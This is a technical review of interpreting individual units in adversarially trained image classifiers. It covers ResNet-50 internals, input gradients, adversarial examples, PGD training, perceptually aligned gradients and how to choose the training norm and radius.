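# Interpreting Individual Units in Adversarially Trained Image Classifiers

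## Units, adversarial training and what it means to interpret a unit

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The classifiers here are convolutional neural networks, which compute those scores through many layers of intermediate numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights (the millions of constants in its arithmetic) until the scores are accurate. No engineer assigns the intermediate numbers a meaning, but after training some of them rise and fall with things a person can recognise, such as fur, wheels or open water. A unit is one of these intermediate numbers, and interpreting it means finding out what in a picture makes it high.

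Researchers have often found units easier to interpret in classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image that are designed to cause errors. They developed this adversarial training for security, and its effect on interpretation was a surprise.

### One image through a ResNet-50

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet-50, the network that recurs throughout this work, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

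The first layer slides 64 filters over the crop, each a seven-by-seven grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is high where the pixels resemble the filter's pattern. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each channel is 112 by 112. A pooling step then reduces it to 56 by 56 by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Sixteen blocks of three convolutional layers each follow, grouped into four stages. The grid stays at 56 cells a side in the first stage and shrinks to 28, 14 and 7 in the next three, while the number of channels leaving each stage grows from 256 to 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Every block adds its result to its input (the "residual" design of the network's name) and then sets negative values to zero.

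What leaves the last stage is therefore 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 values, none of them negative. One cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the crop, though the layers below also carry in information from well outside that square. The network averages the 49 values of each channel, which leaves 2,048 numbers $a_1, \dots, a_{2048}$. These form the penultimate layer. A linear layer then computes the score, or logit, of each class $c$:

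$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{cj}\,a_j$$

A final step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. If $a_j$ is 2 on some image and its weight for the class "drake" is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the logit for "drake", which multiplies the odds of that class by about 1.8 if the other logits don't change. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats such a network as a linear classifier on top of learned features. So much interpretation work concentrates on the penultimate layer mainly because the arithmetic after it is simple enough to follow directly.

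Averaging removes information about where in the picture a channel responded. A channel with the value 9.8 in one cell of the 7 by 7 grid and zero in the other 48 has the same average, 0.2, as a channel with 0.2 in every cell. The location of a response can only be read from the grid itself.

### Units, activations and input gradients

Here, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one number in the penultimate layer, and its activation is the value it takes on a given image. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, the two kinds of unit are nearly the same, since the penultimate number $a_j$ is the average of channel $j$. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns the input into a single number, including weighted mixtures of channels.

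The wider definition responds to a real doubt about whether single units are special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated a single unit, then did the same for random mixtures of units. Both methods produced sets of images with something recognisable in common, on handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs. The researchers concluded that meaning resides in the layer as a whole more than in its individual units. However, they judged the images by eye, without counting how often people could name the shared property, and their networks were not adversarially trained. There is also some reason to expect single units to be special in a ResNet-50, because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each channel separately. Still, if a random mixture can also produce top images with something in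 common, such images are weaker evidence that a single unit is special than they appear.

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Any single phrase describing the unit will be wrong for some of the images that activate it. This error is easy to miss because the images that activate the unit most may all show cats.

The input gradient is the derivative of a chosen output of the network with respect to each pixel value. For a ResNet-50, it has 150,528 values, the same number as the input image, so it can be displayed as an image. If the derivative of a unit's activation with respect to one pixel value is 0.8, raising that value by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.008. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justify this interpretation with a linear approximation. Near a given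 image $I_0$, the score is roughly $w^{T}I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. Pixels with large entries in $w$ need the least change to affect the score the most. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

It matters which output one differentiates. Papers on this subject variously use the loss (the number that training minimises, high when the classifier is wrong), a logit, or a unit's activation. By the chain rule the gradient of a logit is a weighted sum of the gradients of the units,

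$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{cj}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x},$$

and the gradient of the usual loss is in turn a weighted sum over the logits. A sum can look clean while its terms do not. Evidence that a model has readable loss gradients is encouraging for someone who wants to read its units, but it doesn't settle the matter.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

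An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures that a person cannot tell apart. A network correctly classifies the first as a panda but gives a different answer for the second. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one for every image they tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

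Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain adversarial examples. Suppose a score is the sum of $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. Moving every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. Changing each of 150,528 values by only 0.005 therefore raises the score by about $750m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur, and supported this with a one-step attack that assumes linearity. On ImageNet, the attack changed a network's classification of a photograph by altering pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

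Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the ordinary length of $\delta$. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm (or max norm) is the largest single change, ignoring sign. For example, if the changes are 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, the $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.04.

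On full-sized images, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits allow quite different changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on a subset of ImageNet with limits of 1 in $\ell_2$ and 0.005 in $\ell_\infty$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The $\ell_2$ limit permits changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, which is 200 times the change the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. Conversely, changing each of the image's 150,528 values by 0.005 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.94, nearly double the $\ell_2$ limit. A statement that a model is robust at some $\epsilon$ therefore means little unless it also gives the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

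### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted alteration of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

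Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution the examples come from, and $S$ the set of permitted alterations, usually all $\delta$ with norm at most the training radius $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit the procedure starts at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the image and repeats

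$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Each step computes the input gradient of the loss at the current image $x^t$ and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then trims any change larger than $\epsilon$ from the original value. With $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.002$, a value that moves up three times in a row from its original level would end 0.006 above it, so the projection reduces the change to 0.005. For an $\ell_2$ limit, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole of $\delta$ if its length exceeds $\epsilon$. After a set number of steps, the altered image replaces the original, and the weights get an ordinary training update on it. The loop then repeats with the next images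 and the new weights. Each inner step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with seven inner steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The loss surface has many local peaks, so a few gradient steps may not come close to the true worst case. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images of digits and small photographs. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. This result is not a proof, because gradient steps could still miss an isolated higher peak. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the method as still in common use for adversarial training.

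A classifier that has gone through adversarial training is called a robust model, and any other is a standard model. "Robust" describes how the model was trained and doesn't guarantee that it resists attacks. The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

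### Three questions about a unit

When a unit activates strongly on a photograph of a duck on a lake, someone who asks what the unit "means" may be asking any of three questions, each of which requires different tools to answer.

A unit's activation map, a 7 by 7 grid enlarged to the size of the image, shows roughly where in the image the unit responds. The input gradient of the unit's activation shows this pixel by pixel. Both results apply only to that image.

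A map of where a unit responds cannot show which property it responds to. The lower half of the image contains water, but also the colour blue, ripples, horizontal streaks and the duck's reflection. The oldest tool for identifying the property is to look at the images in a dataset that activate the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) listed the weaknesses of this tool in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*: one has to decide how many images to keep, work out what they have in common, and guess which part of each was responsible. Locating the response helps with the last of these. The other tools change pixels to raise the unit's activation. A feature attack alters a real photograph, while activation maximisation generates an image, usually from noise. All these tools produce pictures, and a person or another program still has to name what the pictures show.

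A description of a unit should also hold on new images. If the description is "water", the unit should be active on swimming pools and harbours, but not on blue skies and blue cars. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an explanation as approximating, in terms people understand, the function from input to activation, so an explanation has to cover images on which the activation is low as well as those on which it is high. They also insist that the test images be different from those that suggested the explanation. Picture-making tools cannot perform this test, which requires writing the description down, predicting activations from it, and measuring them. The test would typically reveal a polysemantic unit, for example if the "water" unit were just as active on piano keyboards.

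### Where the methods come from

Activation maximisation is the oldest of the pixel-changing methods. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues applied it to small networks trained without labels, using gradient ascent from random starting images to maximise one unit's activation, and found to their surprise that most starts ended in roughly the same pattern. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classes and, in the same paper, displayed the gradient of a class score on a single photograph as a saliency map. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues noted in passing that training a network on adversarial digits had made its weights more localised and easier to interpret. In experiments they called exploratory, Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that the loss gradients of robust models followed edges and other features that people notice, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping,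 while those of standard models resembled noise. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same contrast in saliency maps, which for robust models kept mainly to the outlines of objects. In the same year Engstrom and colleagues showed that simply maximising one unit in the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50 gave recognisable features. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that much of the case for robust models rested on looking at pictures, and called for a proper study of how far the models agree with human perception. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used robust units to pick out image regions, then added noise to those regions to test whether a standard ResNet-50 depended on them. For one feature of the class "band aid", accuracy fell by 43 points from 81%. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023)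 found that more robustness is not always better, since on CIFAR-10 its measure of gradient quality peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined.

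## Why adversarial training changes input gradients, and which model to choose

The adversarial training objective doesn't specify how gradients should look, and the attack uses them only to find a direction that increases the loss, so the readable loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 need an explanation. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton named this phenomenon "perceptually aligned gradients" in 2019, and later papers use the term for at least two observations. One is that the gradient on a single photograph highlights the parts people consider relevant. The other is that changing a photograph step by step along the gradient of a class turns it into a recognisable picture of that class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* uses the term for both. Locating a unit's feature in a photograph relies on the first property, and generating an image of the feature relies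 on the second.

### The penalty inside the worst-case loss

Most of the mechanism follows from a short calculation. Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient of the loss at an image $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly $L(x) + \delta^{T} g$, so the attacker's problem is to make $\delta^{T} g$ as large as possible. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the best attack is the one from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with gradient entries in place of weights. Each pixel value contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$:

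$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \delta^{T} g = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1$$

The quantity $\|g\|_1$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values. Under an $\ell_2$ limit the best $\delta$ points along $g$ itself, and the gain is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. In general the gain is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm $\|g\|_\star$, which by definition is the largest value of $\delta^{T} g$ over all $\delta$ of norm at most 1. To first order, then,

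$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \|g\|_\star .$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so it approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The norm used to limit the attack determines how the penalty measures the gradient's size.

Suppose one gradient has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, while another has 100 entries of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere. Both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 10. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack raises the loss by about 0.03 for the first gradient and 0.31 for the second, so $\ell_\infty$ training penalises the spread-out gradient ten times as heavily. An $\ell_2$ attack of the same radius raises the loss by about 0.03 for both, so $\ell_2$ training penalises them equally.

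Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, bound the error of this approximation. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, the error for a change of $\ell_2$ length $r$ is at most $\lambda r^2/2$. This bound is small when $r$ is small, but on full-sized images an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 permits an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1. PGD's repeated steps can also find increases in the loss that the first-order formula misses. The penalty therefore describes training well at small radii but less accurately at large ones.

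The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which people don't usually display. For the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, this gradient is $-\nabla p_y / p_y$. Once the network fits its training data and $p_y$ is near 1, the gradient is nearly $-\nabla p_y$, so penalizing it also penalizes the gradient of $p_y$. The penalty affects a single unit's gradient less directly, only through the weighted sums that include that gradient.

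### Sparse gradients, and why a tiny radius differs from none

Statisticians use $\ell_1$ penalties to obtain solutions in which most entries are zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this intuition in a theorem about which classifier adversarial training selects as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer and a single output $f$, trained to separate two classes labelled 0 and 1. The training objective has three terms. The first is the average training loss. The second measures how far the output can move in the wrong direction within $\epsilon$ of each training image. For an image labelled 1, this is the drop from $f(x)$ to the lowest value of $f$ nearby. The third is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The first two terms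 together are exactly adversarial training for certain loss functions and a close variant of it for others.

The theorem concerns a limit. The number of training images $n$ and the number of hidden units both grow, while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ go to zero at the same rate and not too fast (with $n$ hidden units, $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ will do). Under these conditions, and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimises

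$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

among all the functions that achieve the lowest possible expected loss. Here $\mu$ is the distribution of images and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$. The term $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network of this kind can represent $f$. In short, training selects a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, one with small gradients in the $\ell_1$ sense and modest weights.

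This explains why saliency maps from models trained at smaller and smaller radii approach a sparse map, even though the map at $\epsilon = 0$ is noise. If two classifiers have the same expected loss but their gradients have average $\ell_1$ norms of 1 and 10, their objectives differ by about $9\epsilon$ for any positive $\epsilon$. The penalty therefore favors the first classifier however small $\epsilon$ is, but at $\epsilon = 0$ the two objectives are equal. In practice, the difference matters only if training gets within $9\epsilon$ of the optimum. The theorem allows imperfect training, but only if the gap to the optimum shrinks faster than $\epsilon$.

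Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional example with a central square where the two labels are equally likely, so every decision boundary there is equally accurate. Standard training produced a wildly oscillating boundary through the square. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit produced a short boundary that was partly parallel to the axes. Where the boundary is parallel to an axis, the gradient has only one non-zero entry. With an $\ell_2$ limit, the boundary was also short but ran roughly diagonally.

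For images they used Hoyer's measure of sparsity. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

which is 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have equal magnitude. With $d = 100$, the two gradients in the example above score exactly 1 and 0. The measure doesn't change if one multiplies the whole gradient by a constant. This matters because adversarial training shrinks gradients overall, and a simple count of entries below a fixed threshold would rise for that reason alone. On two-layer networks that told frogs from ships, standard training scored about 0.12 with or without weight decay, adversarial training 0.20, and the variant the theorem covers 0.22. ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet showed the same trend, with larger radii giving sparser gradients. On CIFAR-10 even a small radius lowered the $\ell_1$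 norm significantly while leaving accuracy close to that of standard training. Few entries were exactly zero on ImageNet, however. Most were merely very small.

The theorem does not cover these larger networks. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and two classes, and it requires weight decay to shrink along with $\epsilon$, whereas the ResNet-18 experiments held weight decay fixed. The evidence that the mechanism carries over comes from a control in which Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ attacks. The gradients' $\ell_1$ norm changed, but their Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and it fell slightly as the radius grew. The dual-norm calculation predicts this result, whereas sparsity should have risen if every kind of robust training made gradients sparse.

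A sparse gradient can still be uninformative. Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNets (another family of convolutional networks) on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and measured gradient sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when a few entries dominate. They also computed DiffROAR, a score that compares the predictive information a dataset loses by removing the pixels the gradient ranks highest with the information it loses by removing those ranked lowest. A higher score means the ranking is better.

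| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0 | 46.5 | 1.81 |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 90.5 | 56.7 | 2.95 |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 84.1 | 62.0 | 2.12 |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 78.9 | 65.5 | 1.97 |

Sparsity keeps rising with the radius, but the quality of the ranking peaks at the smallest radius and then falls almost back to the standard model's level. The same researchers also tested gradients on synthetic images where they knew which pixels distinguish the classes. Gradients from a standard ResNet-34 highlighted 44% of those pixels, and 16% of the pixels they highlighted were correct. With $\ell_\infty$ training, these figures rose to 65% and 31%, so more than two thirds of the highlighted pixels were still wrong.

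### What the loss leaves undetermined

Another reason to distrust the logit gradients of a standard model is that the training loss does not fully determine them. The softmax computes the probability of class $c$ as $e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Adding the same function $s(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^{s(x)}$, which cancels. Every probability stays the same, and so does the loss on every image, but the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla s$. Since $s$ is arbitrary, it can be chosen to make the gradient of any one logit match any image, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every image can have completely different logit gradients.

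The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, because $s$ cancels there too. The gradient of a log-probability doesn't have it either. Either one is a safer choice than a raw logit for finding out what changes the classifier's decision.

The argument shows that a standard model's logit gradients need not be meaningful. It can't explain why a robust model's gradients are, because adding $s$ doesn't change the adversarial loss either. Something else must shape the part common to all the logits, perhaps the limited set of functions a network can easily represent. In 2021, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that the visual quality of these gradients comes from the classifier's implicit model of the image distribution. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers some indirect support. On CIFAR-10, the researchers summed the logit gradients over all ten classes, which includes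 $10\nabla s$, and found that in moderately robust models the sum resembled the gradient of a generative model's density. Robust training therefore appears to shape the common part of the logits too, even though the loss doesn't constrain it.

### Gradients on and off the manifold of images

Sparsity can't fully explain perceptual alignment, because $\ell_2$ training also gives aligned gradients but doesn't make them sparser by Hoyer's measure. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers an explanation that applies to both norms. It assumes that realistic images lie on a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. From an image $x$, some directions of change follow the surface to other plausible images, such as a bird with its head slightly turned. Nearly all other directions leave the surface and add faint static to the image.

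One can split any input gradient into a part along the surface, $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$, and a part perpendicular to it. The measure of misalignment is the perpendicular share of the squared length:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

If the part along the surface has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 4, then $\rho = 16/25 = 0.64$. Shrinking the perpendicular part to 1 lowers $\rho$ to 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the researchers estimated that the surface has 128 dimensions. A gradient pointing in a random direction would therefore have a $\rho$ of about 0.96, which is one way to explain why a standard gradient looks like static.

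The researchers prove that, for very small random noise, $\rho$ equals the model's squared response to noise perpendicular to the surface divided by its squared response to noise in all directions. A model has aligned gradients exactly when it is relatively insensitive to changes that leave the surface. Because the proof is a first-order expansion, the result is closer to a restatement of alignment than an explanation of what causes it, but it allows a question about how gradient images look to be treated as a question about robustness.

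Attacks and noise penalties treat all directions alike, but the researchers suggest that the classification loss does not, which would explain why robust training reduces the perpendicular part of the gradient in particular. To tell classes apart on real images, the model has to respond to some changes along the surface, so the robustness penalty trades off against accuracy there. Responding to perpendicular changes doesn't help the model classify the training images, so the penalty can shrink the gradient in those directions without reducing accuracy. The researchers show this exactly for linear models with weight decay, whose weights end up as combinations of the training images. They have no rigorous argument for deep networks.

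They also show that the ideal gradient, the log-probability gradient of the best possible classifier, is the gradient of a class's log-density minus a weighted average of the log-density gradients of all classes. Any part of the image that is independent of the class contributes equally to every term and cancels, so only the parts that carry information about the class remain. For cats and dogs photographed against random backgrounds, the gradient would be confined to the animal. But the researchers note that the background can carry information about the class when the set of classes is large and varied, as it is in ImageNet. The ideal gradient for a duck could then include the water behind it. An aligned gradient can therefore highlight spurious features, which makes it useful for finding them.

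To test this explanation, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and measured how the classifiers responded to noise along the surface and perpendicular to it. To measure alignment, they compared each input gradient with the score, the direction in which an image must change to become more probable under the data distribution. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If the model turns a noisy image $x$ into $D(x,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, the estimated score is $(D(x,\sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$. They rated the match between gradient and score with an automatic measure of perceptual similarity, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in an older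 network.

Three regimes appeared, in the same order for every method:

- With too little robustness, the model is accurate but responds more to perpendicular noise than to changes along the surface, and its gradients look like noise.
- In an intermediate range, the response to perpendicular noise has dropped while the response along the surface has hardly changed. Accuracy is still good, and the gradients match the score best.
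- With too much robustness, the response along the surface drops too. Accuracy falls steeply with it and alignment declines.

The decline also appeared on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels when the researchers trained excessively robust models. On full-sized ImageNet, where they used published checkpoints, alignment rose with the radius. The agreement across methods is the best evidence for this account, because the methods have little in common except that they make the model less sensitive. A weakness is that no person judged the gradients. The measurements used the score in place of the ideal gradient and a similarity measure in place of a human viewer.

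### Does alignment make a model robust in return?

If alignment and robustness are two aspects of one property, training a network for alignment should also make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 by training new networks to match the saliency maps of an adversarially trained one. The new networks became more robust. But because the target maps came from a robust model, the new networks may have gained robustness from them in some way other than through alignment. The method also kept gradients small, which improves robustness by itself. Noack and colleagues respond to the first objection by pointing out that smoothing the target maps before training increased robustness further, which simple copying would not explain.

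Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed both complications. They added to the ordinary loss a term that depends only on the angle between the input gradient for each class and a target direction, so the gradient's length is free. No robust model and no altered image enters the training. The simplest targets point from the image towards the average of all the training images of a class. The most principled ones use diffusion models. By Bayes' rule,

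$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

so subtracting the score of a model that ignores the class from the score of one that is given it yields the gradient an ideal classifier would have.

On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and none under strong $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.5. A network trained with diffusion targets classified 55.4% correctly under these attacks, compared with 60.8% for one adversarially trained with the same limit. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255, the diffusion-trained network reached 24.0%, and a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks reached 37.6%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, training with diffusion targets beat adversarial training by nearly 20 percentage points on both clean and $\ell_2$-attacked images.

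Alignment therefore does make models surprisingly robust. It is less clear what we can learn about human perception from these results. Class-average targets are crude and blurred, yet they gave 47.3% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, so some of the benefit may come from smooth, consistent gradients of any kind. Clean accuracy also fell by 15 points with diffusion targets, compared with only 7 with $\ell_2$ adversarial training, so someone who only wants a readable model has little reason to prefer this method on CIFAR-10.

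### Other ways to get readable gradients

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's output with its average over many copies of the image with random noise added, and training on noisy images prepares the network for this. Kaur and colleagues found aligned gradients in such models in 2019, which showed that the effect doesn't depend on adversarial examples. SmoothGrad applies a related idea to a standard model without retraining. It averages the input gradients from many noisy copies of the image, which gives the gradient of the averaged output. The resulting map tends to be sharper than one from a single gradient, but it describes the averaged function rather than the original network. Gong and colleagues also found that small attacks still changed the SmoothGrad maps of standard models considerably, while maps from their adversarially trained models were much more stable.

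Adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty, so one could add the penalty to the loss directly and skip the attack, but the evidence on whether this works is conflicting. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* penalised the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient on CIFAR-10 and found alignment comparable to that from adversarial training. Gong and colleagues added their penalties directly to the loss on larger photographs and got no structured maps, which they attributed to the difficulty of the optimisation. Their penalties included the $\ell_1$ norm, and the networks and images also differed, so either result could be specific to its setting. For full-sized photographs, adversarial training seems the safer choice.

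Gong and colleagues keep the attack but change how it limits the perturbation $\delta$. The attacker maximises the loss minus a function $h(\delta)$, which to first order adds a penalty $h^\star(g)$ to the loss, where $h^\star$ is the convex conjugate of $h$ (the dual norm is a special case). One can therefore choose the gradient structure first and derive the attack from it. A combination of $\ell_1$ and squared $\ell_2$ penalties gave the best DiffROAR score of all their models, 3.24%, at 87.7% accuracy. Maps from two networks trained this way, with different random starting points and a tenth of the training data exchanged, also agreed more closely than maps from standard networks did. A penalty on whole patches, intended to give connected regions, did less well, and at its strongest setting it scored only 0.40% on DiffROAR, far below standard training.

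They also made the penalty depend on where bird experts looked when identifying species. The overlap between the top 5% of gradient pixels and the top 5% of gaze pixels rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell by about 2.6 points. Such a model may be useful as a classifier, but it is a poor choice for studying what classifiers respond to, because its designers decided in advance where the gradient should be.

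### Choosing the norm, radius and checkpoint

The choice of model depends first on which model one wants to understand. Studying a unit in a robust network gives evidence about that network. If the model in use is a standard one, a robust model's units can suggest features to test on it, as *Salient ImageNet* did, but those features still need to be tested on the standard model.

The arguments above favour $\ell_2$ when the layout of the gradient is itself evidence. An $\ell_\infty$ model's gradient concentrates on few pixel values partly because training penalises its $\ell_1$ norm. That penalty discourages the many small gradient entries that a unit responding to a wide expanse of water may need. When the aim is to find a rough location, the cleaner $\ell_\infty$ map may be easier to use. This is a judgement based on the mechanism. Neither Lunk and colleagues nor *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned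 Gradients?* had people interpret units from $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ models of equal accuracy, which would settle the matter. The choice of training also affects how much a network relies on shape or texture, so a reader should compare units only between models trained with the same norm.

The best evidence for choosing a small radius comes from *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020). Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at four $\ell_\infty$ radii and measured its accuracy on clean and attacked images.

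| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) | Attacked at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

The network trained at 1/255 gives almost no defence against attacks of 8/255 and has lost no accuracy, but its gradients aligned with the image, like those of the more robust networks. When Aggarwal and colleagues applied a large attack of 32/255, it only added noise to the standard network's images, while the images from the adversarially trained networks often began to look like another class, with cats turning into dogs and trucks into cars. The researchers judged both results by eye. They also found supporting evidence by measuring how well classifiers located the bird in photographs of 200 species. They used each classifier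 to draw a box around the bird and counted the box as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half. A standard ResNet-50 was correct on 60% of images, and networks trained at three increasing radii were correct on 78%, 75% and 70%. The standard network identified the species correctly 81% of the time, and the other three did so 79%, 76% and 70% of the time.

The smallest radius in that experiment was the best on both counts, as it was in Gong and colleagues' table. On CIFAR-10, the similarity to the score peaked at a somewhat larger, intermediate radius. These results are compatible if gradients become readable at small radii and improve for a while as the radius grows, while accuracy keeps falling. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. The largest radius lowered accuracy by under 4 points on CIFAR-10's ten classes and by 11 points on the birds, where the classes differ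 in fine detail.

A radius doesn't carry over from one image size to another, particularly in $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3/255. Spread over a 224 by 224 crop, it changes each value by about 0.33/255, seven times less. An ImageNet model trained with an $\ell_2$ radius copied from a CIFAR-10 paper would therefore be much closer to a standard model than intended.

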